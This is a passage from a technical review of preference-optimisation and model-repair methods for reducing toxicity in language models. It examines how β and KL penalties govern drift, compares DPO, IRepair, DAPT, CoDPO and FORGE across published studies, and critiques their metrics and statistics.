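|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Repair with little drift | 0.768 | 0.220 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Repair with much drift | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.001 | 1.29 |

The DPO loss is the same for both repairs, although one is almost 20 times as far from the reference model as the other. KL-constrained RLHF would favour the closer one if "teacher" and "friend" had equal rewards. DPO training starts at the reference model and takes small steps, which often keeps it near the closer kind of solution. But the loss doesn't ensure this, and probability can move to responses outside the pair, as happens in likelihood displacement.

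The loss also fails to enforce the constraint when the preferences never disagree. At the optimum for a 90% preference, nine of every ten comparisons widen the gap, each with a weight of 0.1 in the gradient, and the tenth narrows it with a weight of 0.9, so the effects cancel. The gap stops growing because some people chose the other response.

Many data sets contain only one judgement per pair. If no similar pair contradicts that judgement, as in the standard toxicity data, the gap that minimises the DPO loss is infinite for every value of β. In that case, β affects how quickly the gap grows but does not limit it.

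### Does a larger β keep the model closer to the reference?

If a fraction P of people prefer the chosen response, the optimal gap is

h* = ln( P / (1 − P) ) / β

For a 90% preference, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows by ln 9 / β, or about 22 when β is 0.1 and 4.4 when β is 0.5. The chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one therefore grows by a factor of 3.5 billion when β is 0.1 and 81 when β is 0.5. These factors look extreme because they apply to whole responses. If each response has 100 tokens and the change is spread evenly, an increase of 22 in the gap changes each token's log-probability by only 0.11.

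At the optimum, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as its role in the original objective implies. Early in training, however, a larger β can move the model further from the reference, because β scales the gradient. The first gradient is five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1.

The table shows both effects for a 90% preference, assuming plain gradient descent that adjusts the gap directly with a step size of 1.

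| Steps | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| Optimum | 22.0 | 4.4 |

After 10 steps, the model trained with the larger β has moved almost four times as far as the one trained with the smaller β, but after 1,000 steps the ratio is reversed. With unanimous preferences, the gaps after 1,000 steps would be about 22 and 11, and both would continue to grow.

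Most developers use optimisers such as Adam or RMSProp instead of plain gradient descent. These divide each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. If β makes every gradient five times as large, the divisor also becomes about five times as large, and the update hardly changes. The early advantage of a large β should therefore mostly disappear.

These optimisers also weaken the slowdown that normally comes with a growing gap, because they scale the gradients back up when those of most pairs shrink together. A developer who relies on β to limit unanimous preferences may therefore get less protection than the formula suggests.

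### Evidence for the opposite claim

Two recent works associate a high β with more drift. One of them, *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026), states that a low β makes gradients too weak to learn from ambiguous preferences, while a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift. This describes β's effect early in training but not its effect on the optimum.

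Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop raises β for batches on which the model is uncertain, to enforce larger margins. The slow loop uses a smoothed estimate of the KL divergence to regulate drift. Chai reports consistent improvements over fixed, scheduled and other adaptive values of β. Measuring the divergence is an advantage, since it can't be determined from the DPO loss. But if the slow loop responds to excessive drift by lowering β, it makes the next steps smaller while moving the optimum further from the reference.

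The other work, *Value Drifts* by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), studied how training changes the opinions a model expresses. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They measured value drift as the change in the average probability of each stance.

On two standard preference data sets, DPO changed these stances little, because the chosen and rejected responses usually expressed similar views. Bhatia and colleagues then used a larger model to write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained models to prefer one side or the other with three methods:

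- DPO.
- PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm used in RLHF, with an explicit KL penalty.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model.

The table gives results on immigration for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The last two columns show how much the probability of the chosen stance changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | KL coefficient | Learning rate | Support chosen | Opposition chosen |
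|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.00001 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | None | 0.0000005 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty. However, SimPO has no KL constraint and still changed the model much less than DPO did. A plausible reason is that the learning rate was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. The methods also differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot separate these causes, but it does show that the KL coefficient alone does not determine how much a model changes.

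They also varied β for one model on three topics. With PPO, a larger β led to less drift, as expected. With DPO, they report that a smaller β led to less drift, which they attribute to the model staying closer to the reference. That explanation conflicts with the objective from which DPO is derived.

The result may still be right. Here "value drift" mostly means the change the training pairs were designed to produce, so a small β could have reduced drift simply because the model learned less. We would expect this from the table of gaps when training is short and uses plain gradient descent.

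The timing offers little support for that explanation, though. At the default β of 0.1, the supportive share on immigration came close to its peak after 45% of the training, so the run probably did not end too early. But a share cannot exceed one, so it can level off while the log-ratio gap keeps growing. Measuring the gap and the KL divergence throughout training at each β would settle the question.

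### The original β experiment

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues treated β as a setting for how conservative training should be. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps, they measured how positive the continuations were and the model's KL divergence from the reference model.

DPO gave the most positive text at every level of divergence. It outperformed PPO even when PPO had direct access to the sentiment classifier that defined success. Rafailov and colleagues present the runs together as one trade-off, so the experiment doesn't show how much divergence each β produced.

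The data also suited DPO unusually well. The reference model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier ranked the continuations within each of the six possible pairs. The pairs therefore covered text the model was likely to generate, whereas the toxic responses in the standard repair data were produced by deliberate steering.

In the same work, Rafailov and colleagues raised the possibility of over-optimisation, in which a model improves on its training objective while its responses get worse. They had noticed a slight decline in quality late in their dialogue training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. In 2024, Rafailov and other co-authors found that models trained with DPO and similar methods do get worse as they move further from the reference model, much as they do with RLHF. That early finding led researchers to look for better constraints.

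### Replacing the KL divergence

The DPO derivation also works with other measures of distance between the model and the reference. An f-divergence averages a function f of the probability ratio u = p / p_ref over the reference model's responses. Using one in place of the KL penalty gives f-divergence DPO, with the loss

L = −ln σ( β f′(u⁺) − β f′(u⁻) )

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, and f′ is the derivative of f. Ordinary DPO uses f′(u) = ln u, apart from a constant that cancels.

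Chi-squared preference optimisation adds a chi-squared divergence, which penalises the squared change in the ratio, and uses f′(u) = u + ln u. The table shows the change in probability that each choice of divergence requires for a 90% preference at β = 0.1, if only one of the two responses changes.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Required rise of chosen response | Required fall of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
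| KL from repaired to reference (DPO) | ln u | 3.5 billion-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |
| KL from reference to repaired | −1/u | No rise is enough | 23-fold |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u + ln u | 20-fold | 1.3 billion-fold |

Chi-squared preference optimisation sharply limits how much probability a chosen response needs to gain. This matters for over-optimisation, where training may greatly raise the probability of responses that were rare under the reference model and for which the data provides little evidence. But the method hardly limits how far the probability of rejected responses falls.

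With the KL divergence taken from the reference model to the repaired model, the preference is satisfied once the rejected response has become 23 times less likely. This protects behaviour the reference model already had, but it may leave too much of a fault in place. At β = 0.01, the rejected response must become about 221 times less likely. Whichever divergence is used, the loss uses only the responses in the preference pairs, so it does not directly protect unrelated text.

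### Adding a penalty at each token

Token-level DPO compares the models more fully. At each position in a response, it calculates the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution to the current model's, and it adds these up to get K(y). Its first version uses the loss

L = −ln σ( βh − β( K(y⁻) − K(y⁺) ) )

Like DAPT+KL, this compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, but only along the paired responses, and only the difference between the two responses' totals counts. If the model differs from the reference by the same amount on both responses, the extra terms cancel.

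A larger K(y⁺) lowers the loss, so the formula rewards departure on the chosen response. A second version removes this reward by treating K(y⁺) as a constant when computing the gradient. This version discourages departure on the rejected response but doesn't restrain it on the chosen one.

### Moving the reference or adjusting β

TR-DPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current model. Each replacement resets every gap to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5, so training can start widening the gaps again. If fitting a preference requires a gap of 22 and the model reaches it before each replacement, the total gap from the original model is 44 after two rounds and 66 after three. The constraint limits how far the model moves between replacements, but not how far it moves overall. This is a drawback for repair because the developer wants to preserve the original model.

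Other methods keep the reference model and vary β. β-DPO sets one value per batch from the average size of the implicit reward margins. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, criticise it for ignoring differences between pairs in the same batch. Their method, ε-DPO, chooses a value for each pair at every step:

1. It considers a slightly smaller value, β / (1 + ε), and a slightly larger one, β / (1 − ε), where ε is a small positive number.
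2. It estimates how a model trained with each value would score every token. For the smaller β, the estimate is (1 + ε) times the current model's score minus ε times the reference model's score. For the larger β, it is (1 − ε) times the current score plus ε times the reference score.
3. It calculates the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the current model and both estimates.
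4. If this difference falls steadily as β increases, it uses the smaller β for that pair. If the difference rises steadily, it uses the larger one. Otherwise it keeps β unchanged.
5. After the update, the average of the values it used becomes the starting β for the next step.

The method needs no additional forward passes, because DPO already runs both models on every pair.

For one-token responses, the difference in step 3 falls as β rises exactly when the log-ratio gap is positive. ε-DPO therefore lowers β for pairs the model already ranks better than the reference does, and raises β for pairs the model ranks worse. Raising β immediately increases the gradient for those pairs, so the rule relies partly on the early effect of β.

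On general chat benchmarks, ε-DPO outperformed ordinary DPO and most of the other preference-training methods that Lee, Han and colleagues tested. On dialogue data, it also achieved a better trade-off between response quality and KL divergence than TR-DPO. These results are a reason to use it for training better assistants. But it is designed to relax the KL constraint where that helps learning, so a developer repairing one fault would also need to know how it affects unrelated behaviour.

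### Drift in an attribute the preferences did not target

Chosen and rejected responses often differ in more than the quality that people or classifiers judged. In Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, each response also has a cost, c, such as its length or whether its answer is wrong. The model's expected cost on a pair is

q · c(y⁺) + (1 − q) · c(y⁻), where q = p(y⁺|x) / ( p(y⁺|x) + p(y⁻|x) )

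Liu and Yan define constraint drift as the change in the average expected cost during training. They call a pair a conflict pair if the preferred response has the higher cost, and a matching pair otherwise.

Conflict pairs tend to raise the cost, and matching pairs tend to lower it. Liu and Yan estimate the balance before training with the ratio

ρ = total cost saved by the chosen responses in matching pairs / total cost added by them in conflict pairs

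A value below 1 predicts that the cost will rise. This test is equivalent to checking whether the chosen responses have a higher average cost than the rejected ones, so a developer could check length, dialect or any other attribute that can be scored in the same way. The estimate applies to small early updates and assumes that a given difference in cost changes the expected cost equally strongly in conflict pairs and matching pairs.

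For example, one set contains answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The preference favours detailed explanations, but the preferred answer is wrong in 71% of pairs. Since each answer is either right or wrong, ρ is about 29/71, or 0.4. DPO should therefore have the unintended effect of making wrong answers more likely.

Liu and Yan's correction, Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), changes the loss to

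L = −w · ln σ( βh + βλΔc )

where Δc is the cost of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The weight w is 1 for matching pairs and lower for severe conflict pairs, with an average over the conflict pairs equal to ρ. The other change, λΔc, makes training push conflict pairs less and matching pairs more. Every 500 steps, the software estimates the cost on the training pairs and increases λ, up to a limit, if the cost has risen.

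They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The table gives the drift from two experiments. The first varied the average weight of the conflict pairs, and the second compared DPO with CoDPO. Drift is measured in characters for HelpSteer2, a set of general assistant responses, and in percentage points of wrong answers for the other datasets. ARC consists of science questions, and Math-Calc uses GSM8K problems with a preference for more calculations.

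| Data | DPO without conflict pairs | DPO, first experiment | DPO, second experiment | CoDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | −46 | +20 | +59 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K | −13.8 | +5.9 | +12.9 | +8.2 |
| ARC | −11.6 | +1.9 | +5.5 | +4.6 |
| Math-Calc | −13.6 | +2.6 | +7.1 | +6.6 |

In the first experiment, the cost rose steadily as the conflict pairs gained weight, which supports the idea of a balance between the two kinds of pairs. The ratio also predicted the direction of drift on all six data sets that Liu and Yan tried, including a safety set with few conflicts, where drift was negligible. It predicted the balance point less accurately, with errors of 0.05 to 0.30.

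The evidence for the correction is weaker. In the second experiment, CoDPO reduced drift by 68% on HelpSteer2 but only 7% on Math-Calc. Plain DPO's drift also differs between the two experiments, although Liu and Yan report identical preference scores for it in both. Their main text does not explain the difference. Compared with plain DPO's drift in the first experiment, CoDPO barely reduced drift on HelpSteer2 and increased it on the other three.

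CoDPO still learned preferences while achieving these results. On HelpSteer2, the average probability q of the preferred response rose from 0.454 before training to 0.566 with DPO and 0.640 with CoDPO. Removing all the conflict pairs raised it only to 0.489. However, both q and the drift measure use stored responses, so they do not show whether the model's new answers became longer or less accurate. When an automatic judge compared new HelpSteer2 answers from CoDPO and DPO, 75.5% of the comparisons were ties.

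### Does a small KL divergence guarantee small drift in what matters?

Liu and Yan do not report KL divergence, so their experiments cannot show how closely it tracks constraint drift. The experiments do show that β alone cannot control the drift. With β fixed at 0.1, changing only the weight of the conflict pairs moved the drift on HelpSteer2 from −46 to +20 characters.

A small KL divergence provides only a loose mathematical guarantee. If an attribute is either present or absent in each response, its probability can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. A KL of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and a KL of 0.5 allows up to 50. Above 2, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues set target KL values of 3 to 12 for PPO.

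A rare behaviour can become much more or less frequent while the KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reference model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers to a prompt. If a repair raised this to 5% without changing the relative probabilities within the dangerous answers or within the other answers, the KL divergence would be only 0.04.

Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes. If a repair leaves the model's answers to 99% of prompts unchanged and produces a KL divergence of 5 on the remaining 1%, the average is 0.05. A developer who cares about that 1% has to test those prompts separately.

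## Which method repaired best when all were tested on the same fault?

IRepair+KL left the least toxicity on average in both studies that compared the methods directly. Adding the KL penalty to DAPT reduced drift in every model, but the studies' results conflict on whether it helps DAPT remove toxicity. In the second study, DPO was the best method on one model and the worst on another.

### The two studies

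Imtiaz and colleagues designed IRepair and ran their comparison to test it. Later in 2025, Li and Wang used the same five methods to study how developers should choose repair examples. They also repaired each model with the full set of examples, and the results of those runs can be compared with the first study's.

| | Imtiaz and colleagues | Li and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion), GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | The same three and Pythia (2.8 billion) |
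| Training data | 24,576 toxicity pairs | The same pairs |
| Random seeds | One | Several |
| Test prompts for toxicity | 1,199 | 50 |
| Settings | Tuned for each method | Standard settings from earlier work, with some tuning |

Imtiaz and colleagues tuned their learning rates on 50 separate challenge prompts and part of the WikiText-2 test text. They chose 0.000001 for DAPT and DPO, 0.000005 for DAPT+KL, 0.00002 for IRepair and 0.00005 for IRepair+KL. Each method used one rate for all three models, so a rate that suited one model may have been wrong for another.

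The methods also trained on different amounts of the data, because each run stopped when the loss on held-out examples no longer improved. DPO ran for 2,000 to 2,325 steps of four pairs each, covering about a third of the set. DAPT on GPT-2 XL ran for 11,775 steps, almost two passes through the set.

### Results from single runs

Each cell gives the toxicity score, WikiText-2 perplexity and LAMBADA perplexity, as Imtiaz and colleagues measured them. Lower is better for all three.

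| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 41.5 / 19.4 / 30.4 | 48.2 / 17.4 / 28.1 | 40.9 / 14.6 / 24.2 | 43.5 |
| DAPT | 12.0 / 27.0 / 43.6 | 39.7 / 23.0 / 38.9 | 31.6 / 17.0 / 27.7 | 27.8 |
| DAPT+KL | 13.9 / 23.0 / 34.7 | 5.2 / 20.1 / 34.7 | 37.9 / 16.2 / 27.3 | 19.0 |
| DPO | 15.0 / 24.1 / 38.8 | 22.7 / 21.0 / 36.3 | 12.3 / 16.7 / 26.4 | 16.7 |
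| IRepair | 7.7 / 20.9 / 32.5 | 10.7 / 18.2 / 29.2 | 5.7 / 16.6 / 27.2 | 8.0 |
| IRepair+KL | 5.1 / 22.4 / 30.9 | 4.7 / 18.2 / 31.8 | 4.9 / 16.5 / 26.9 | 4.9 |

IRepair+KL had the lowest toxicity on every model. On both GPT-2 models, it also had lower perplexity than DAPT, DAPT+KL and DPO on WikiText-2 and LAMBADA. On GPT-Neo the perplexities were close, but DAPT+KL did slightly better on WikiText-2 and DPO did slightly better on LAMBADA.

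Imtiaz and colleagues summarise this as IRepair being 43.6% more effective than DPO, based on average toxicity reductions of 88.7% and 61.8%. The gap looks larger when measured by remaining toxicity, which was 4.9 for IRepair and 16.7 for DPO. On GPT-2 XL, DAPT+KL reduced toxicity to 5.2, while IRepair without the penalty reduced it to 10.7, so their claim that both versions of IRepair beat every other method on every model is not quite right.

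DAPT+KL has a much better average than DAPT only because of GPT-2 XL, where toxicity was 5.2 with the KL penalty and 39.7 without it. On the other two models, DAPT did slightly better, with average toxicity of 21.8 against 25.9 for DAPT+KL.

Even on GPT-2 XL, the penalty may not have caused the difference, because DAPT+KL ran at five times DAPT's learning rate. DAPT's rate may have been too low for that model. Imtiaz and colleagues argue that the higher rate is a benefit of the penalty, which limits the damage that larger steps would do. This is plausible, but they report no run of plain DAPT at the higher rate.

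### Results from repeated runs

In Li and Wang's results below, each cell gives the toxicity score followed by the sum of the two perplexities. Each sum is the overall score they report for that run minus the toxicity score. The toxicity of IRepair+KL on GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo also comes from their combined scores.

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Pythia | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
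| Before repair | 41.9 / 51.8 | 44.8 / 47.4 | 39.7 / 40.4 | 39.0 / 32.7 | 41.3 |
| DAPT | 28.2 / 89.0 | 12.8 / 71.5 | 32.1 / 67.5 | 33.8 / 48.8 | 26.7 |
| DAPT+KL | 30.9 / 65.6 | 14.9 / 58.2 | 32.0 / 49.1 | 35.9 / 37.3 | 28.4 |
| DPO | 30.6 / 53.8 | 27.0 / 72.4 | 23.5 / 43.7 | 12.2 / 41.0 | 23.3 |
| IRepair | 19.2 / 62.5 | 15.3 / 53.0 | 20.8 / 52.0 | 18.8 / 43.6 | 18.5 |
| IRepair+KL | 14.8 / 57.9 | 10.5 / 48.9 | 10.5 / 44.2 | 24.1 / 39.8 | 15.0 |

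IRepair+KL again had the lowest average toxicity, but on the three models used in both studies, the toxicity remaining after repair was two to three times as high as in the first study. On Pythia, the largest model and the only new one, DPO did better than both versions of IRepair.

DAPT's failure on GPT-2 XL did not recur. Li and Wang's runs averaged 12.8, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the earlier result of 39.7 looks like the product of chance in a single run or an unsuitable learning rate. Without that result, DAPT+KL would have had no advantage over DAPT in average toxicity in the first study either.

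DPO's performance depended on the model, and the pattern was partly consistent across the studies. On GPT-2 XL, DAPT+KL beat DPO on toxicity and both perplexities each time. On GPT-Neo, DPO removed more toxicity than DAPT or DAPT+KL each time, and on Pythia its lead was even wider.

One possible reason is that GPT-2 generated the training pairs. DAPT trains only on the non-toxic responses, which may do little to discourage abuse in a model from another family. DPO also trains on the toxic responses. This would not explain why DPO did poorly on GPT-2 XL, and neither study tested this explanation.

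### What the KL penalty changed

The penalty had its clearest effect on drift. The next table shows how many points DAPT added to each perplexity without and with the penalty.

| Study | Model | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imtiaz and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 7.5 → 3.5 | 13.2 → 4.3 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 5.6 → 2.7 | 10.8 → 6.6 |
| | GPT-Neo | 2.4 → 1.6 | 3.5 → 3.1 |
| Li and Wang | GPT-2 XL | 8.7 → 5.2 | 15.4 → 5.7 |
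| | GPT-Neo | 8.7 → 4.0 | 18.5 → 4.8 |
| | Pythia | 5.5 → 2.3 | 10.6 → 2.3 |

The penalty reduced every increase in perplexity. In Li and Wang's runs on GPT-Neo and Pythia, it cut the increase by a little over half on WikiText-2 and by about three quarters on LAMBADA. On GPT-2 Large, the combined increase in the two perplexities fell from 37.1 to 13.7 points.

In Li and Wang's runs, toxicity with and without the penalty differed by less than 3 points on every model, so the lower drift did not come from a much weaker repair. This is better evidence for the penalty than the difference in average toxicity that Imtiaz and colleagues found. But DAPT barely repaired GPT-Neo and Pythia, with or without the penalty. The penalty preserved ordinary behaviour during a strong repair only on GPT-2 XL, where toxicity was 14.9 with the penalty and 12.8 without it, and the penalty cut the added perplexity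 by more than half.

The penalty had a less consistent effect on IRepair. In Li and Wang's study, it lowered the summed perplexity on all four models and toxicity on three, but toxicity on Pythia rose from 18.8 to 24.1. In the first study, toxicity fell on all three models while some perplexities rose, for example from 29.2 to 31.8 on LAMBADA for GPT-2 XL. IRepair+KL's learning rate in that study was two and a half times IRepair's, which may have offset the penalty's protection.

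### How much the results vary between runs

Li and Wang repeated their key experiments with different seeds. Among the full-data runs, the standard deviation of toxicity ranged from 2.2 points (IRepair+KL on GPT-2 XL) to 16.6 points (DAPT+KL on GPT-2 Large).

A spread that large suggests that some runs repaired the model and others failed. DAPT+KL on GPT-2 Large averaged 30.9, and a failed repair would leave toxicity near its original 41.9. For example, three failures at 42 and two successes at 12 would give an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 16.4. A developer who trains once would then get a score near 42 or 12, not near the average. The single runs of DAPT+KL in the first study look similarly mixed, with scores of 5.2, 13.9 and 37.9.

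How much weight a gap deserves depends on the number of runs. Li and Wang's average repair times are all multiples of 0.2 seconds, as they would be for five runs timed in whole seconds. With five runs per method, the gaps in toxicity would have these standard errors:

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| DPO below DAPT on Pythia | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| DAPT below DPO on GPT-2 XL | 14.2 | 4.5 |
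| IRepair below DAPT on GPT-2 Large | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| DPO below IRepair on Pythia | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| DAPT below DAPT+KL on GPT-2 XL | 2.1 | 6.2 |

A gap smaller than about two standard errors can easily arise by chance, and even two is a lenient threshold with so few runs. The first two gaps are probably real, but the last three could disappear if someone repeated the experiment.

Imtiaz and colleagues also print a margin after each average, such as 4.9 ± 0.1 for IRepair+KL, and take the small margin as a sign of stability. The margin is the standard error across the three models, each run once. A small margin means the models ended at nearly the same toxicity, but a second run on the same model could still give a different result. Across Li and Wang's runs on Pythia, IRepair+KL had a standard deviation of 11.2.

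### Scores that combine toxicity and perplexity

A method that reduces toxicity more can also cause more drift, so each group combined its measures into a single score. Neither score is a sound basis for ranking the methods.

Li and Wang's Overall Performance Score adds the toxicity score and the two perplexities, and lower is better. They acknowledge that the three quantities have different scales and call the result a coarse measure. The ranking depends on the units, and scoring toxicity from 0 to 100 is only a convention. On the classifier's original scale from 0 to 1, removing all toxicity would lower the sum by less than half a point. Every repair with the full data raised the summed perplexity by more than a point, so on this scale leaving each model unrepaired would score better than any of these repairs.

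The score also weights a point of toxicity the same as a point of perplexity. By this measure, DAPT made three of the four models worse than no repair. On GPT-2 Large, it raised the score from 93.8 to 117.2 while lowering toxicity by almost 14 points. A company running a public chat service might accept that trade-off, but one using the model to rank search results might not.

Imtiaz and colleagues instead divide toxicity by perplexity and treat a lower ratio as a better trade-off. They use it to defend IRepair on GPT-Neo, where some other methods had slightly lower perplexity. But damage to the model can improve this ratio, because doubling perplexity at the same toxicity halves it. On GPT-2 XL, IRepair+KL had lower toxicity than DAPT+KL (4.7 versus 5.2) and lower WikiText-2 perplexity (18.2 versus 20.1), yet both methods have a ratio of 0.26.

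It is safer to call one method better only when it has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity. By that standard, IRepair+KL beat DAPT on every model in both studies. It also beat DAPT+KL on every model except GPT-Neo in the first study and Pythia in the second. The results against DPO were mixed. In Li and Wang's study, IRepair+KL beat DPO on both measures only for GPT-2 XL. On GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo, it left about half as much toxicity as DPO but had slightly higher perplexity. On Pythia, it left twice as much toxicity but had slightly lower perplexity.

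### Different prompts and a changing classifier

The number of prompts limits how precisely a test can measure toxicity. If the scores of individual continuations have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,199 prompts. Using the same prompts for every method removes part of this error from comparisons between them, but 50 prompts may still not represent the full challenge set.

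Another possible problem is that Li and Wang tested the methods on the same prompts that had guided the choice of settings. This would be the case if their 50 prompts are the ones Imtiaz and colleagues used for tuning and they reused learning rates from that study.

Li and Wang sometimes describe their scores as toxicity rates, in per cent, but the scores are almost certainly averages, like those in the first study. A percentage of 50 prompts would have to be a multiple of 2, and unrepaired GPT-2 XL scored 44.78.

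The classifier can also change between studies. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Jigsaw frequently retrains the Perspective API, and that testing the same models at different times led to different findings. Li and Wang used one version throughout, so this problem doesn't affect their comparisons between methods, but it can affect comparisons of their scores with those of Imtiaz and colleagues. For the unrepaired models, the two sets of scores differ by 0.4 to 3.4 points, which a new version of the classifier or the smaller set of prompts could explain.

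Researchers who want to repeat the experiment will soon need another classifier. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access and higher quotas in February 2026, before the closure in December, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. The published averages cannot be converted to a newer classifier's scores, but anyone who still has the repaired models' outputs could use that classifier to score them all again.

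### What perplexity can miss

Even perplexity, which needs no outside service, differed between the two studies. For the unrepaired models, Li and Wang's values on WikiText-2 are 6% to 8% higher than Imtiaz and colleagues', although the weights and test text should be the same. The two groups must have prepared the text or calculated the average differently. A rise in perplexity is therefore meaningful only when compared with the starting value from the same study.

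WikiText-2 may also understate the damage because it resembles the training prompts. In Li and Wang's runs, DAPT raised perplexity more on LAMBADA than on WikiText-2 in all four models. On GPT-2 Large, for example, perplexity rose by 83% on LAMBADA and 55% on WikiText-2.

Li and Wang point out that perplexity does not always track performance on real tasks, and they recommend testing those tasks directly. Neither study did, so the results do not show whether a repaired model still answers factual questions, writes working code or handles African-American English as well as before. Perplexity barely differed between the copies of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues trained on toxic and on non-toxic text, so it cannot replace such tests.

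Low toxicity doesn't show that a model's output is useful, either. A model that wrote harmless nonsense after every prompt would have a nearly perfect toxicity score. Its perplexity would probably rise sharply, but perplexity might not reveal a smaller loss of quality, such as more repetition, because it measures how well the model predicts existing text.

### Compute, memory and time

All the repairs needed little computing power. In the first study, every run fitted on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the longest took about two hours. The table shows the computing resources used, averaged over the models in each study. The first three columns come from Imtiaz and colleagues.

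| | Compute per token, relative to DAPT | Peak memory (GiB) | Training steps | Minutes, Imtiaz and colleagues | Minutes, Li and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 1.0 | 20.7 | 6,992 | 60 | 49 |
| DAPT+KL | 1.7 | 24.5 | 3,467 | 31 | 45 |
| DPO | 2.0 | 26.1 | 2,183 | 17 | 31 |
| IRepair | 1.4 | 19.3 | 4,975 | 25 | 76 |
| IRepair+KL | 2.1 | 22.7 | 4,383 | 33 | 54 |

DPO was the fastest method on average in both studies. It needs twice as much computation per token as DAPT, but its loss on held-out pairs stopped improving after far fewer steps. It used the most memory, mainly because the software kept the reference model loaded and processed two responses per prompt.

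IRepair took less than half as long to train as DAPT in the first study but 1.5 times as long in the second. DAPT's average time in the first study is high because of a two-hour run on GPT-2 XL, which also failed to remove the toxicity. Training time depends heavily on when each run stops, so computation per token is a better guide to what a much larger model would need.

### FORGE, a method that checks each edit

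A newer method works on individual toxic sentences instead of a large training set. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, combine weight editing with a test that every edit has to pass. For each prompt in a small repair set, the software does the following:

1. It has the model write a continuation, always taking the most probable token, and scores the text after each token with a toxicity classifier. It stops at the first point where the score exceeds 0.1.
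2. It removes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the text again. The token whose removal lowers the score most marks the place to repair.
3. It tries the 30 most probable tokens at that place and sorts them into those that keep the text toxic and those that do not. The most probable harmless token becomes the target.
4. It edits the weights so that the model prefers the target to the leading toxic tokens.
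5. It has the model write the whole continuation again. If the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02, it undoes the edit. Otherwise it keeps the edit and looks for the next toxic token.

Hsu and colleagues built two versions of the fourth step. One edits the output layer, which turns the hidden vector into a score for each token. It looks for a small change that raises the target's score at least 0.1 above those of the toxic tokens and keeps the model's first choice the same on a set of neutral prompts and earlier repairs. The scores for a given hidden vector depend linearly on the layer's weights, so the software can meet these conditions exactly instead of approaching them by training.

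The other version edits feed-forward layers in the middle and later blocks. It uses neutral text to estimate which directions in the layers' inputs matter for ordinary writing, then removes the part of each edit that would affect those directions.

The guarantees apply only to the sentences the software has repaired, not to new prompts with the same fault. The final check could also, in principle, let a sentence's toxicity score rise by 0.3, because each accepted edit may add up to 0.02 and the software may make 15 edits to one sentence.

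The researchers tested FORGE on gender bias. They gave five models 1,886 prompts that mention people of different genders and sexes, scored the continuations with Detoxify, and measured how far each group's average toxicity was from the overall average. They compared FORGE with two kinds of ordinary training on the same few dozen repair prompts. One updated all the weights, and the other, LoRA, trained a small low-rank addition to the output layer. Both made the toxic continuations less likely and used training on clean text to preserve the model's language ability.

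Each cell gives the reduction in average toxicity, followed by the rise in perplexity on WikiText-2.

| | LoRA | All weights | FORGE, output layer | FORGE, feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68% / 27% | 80% / 407% | 71% / 7% | 91% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 108% | 70% / 8,188% | 76% / 7% | 72% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% / 21% | 64% / 3,110% | 90% / 6% | 71% / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32% / 69% | 97% / 7,438% | 87% / 20% | 88% / 20% |
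| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% / 188% | 92% / 29,620% | 76% / 12% | 94% / 11% |

Both versions of FORGE removed at least 70% of the toxicity and raised perplexity by no more than about 20%. The differences between groups shrank by 70% to 99.5%. Training all the weights also removed most of the toxicity, but only by destroying the models' ability to write. The result on Llama-3.2-3B is an extreme example of why toxicity should be measured together with drift.

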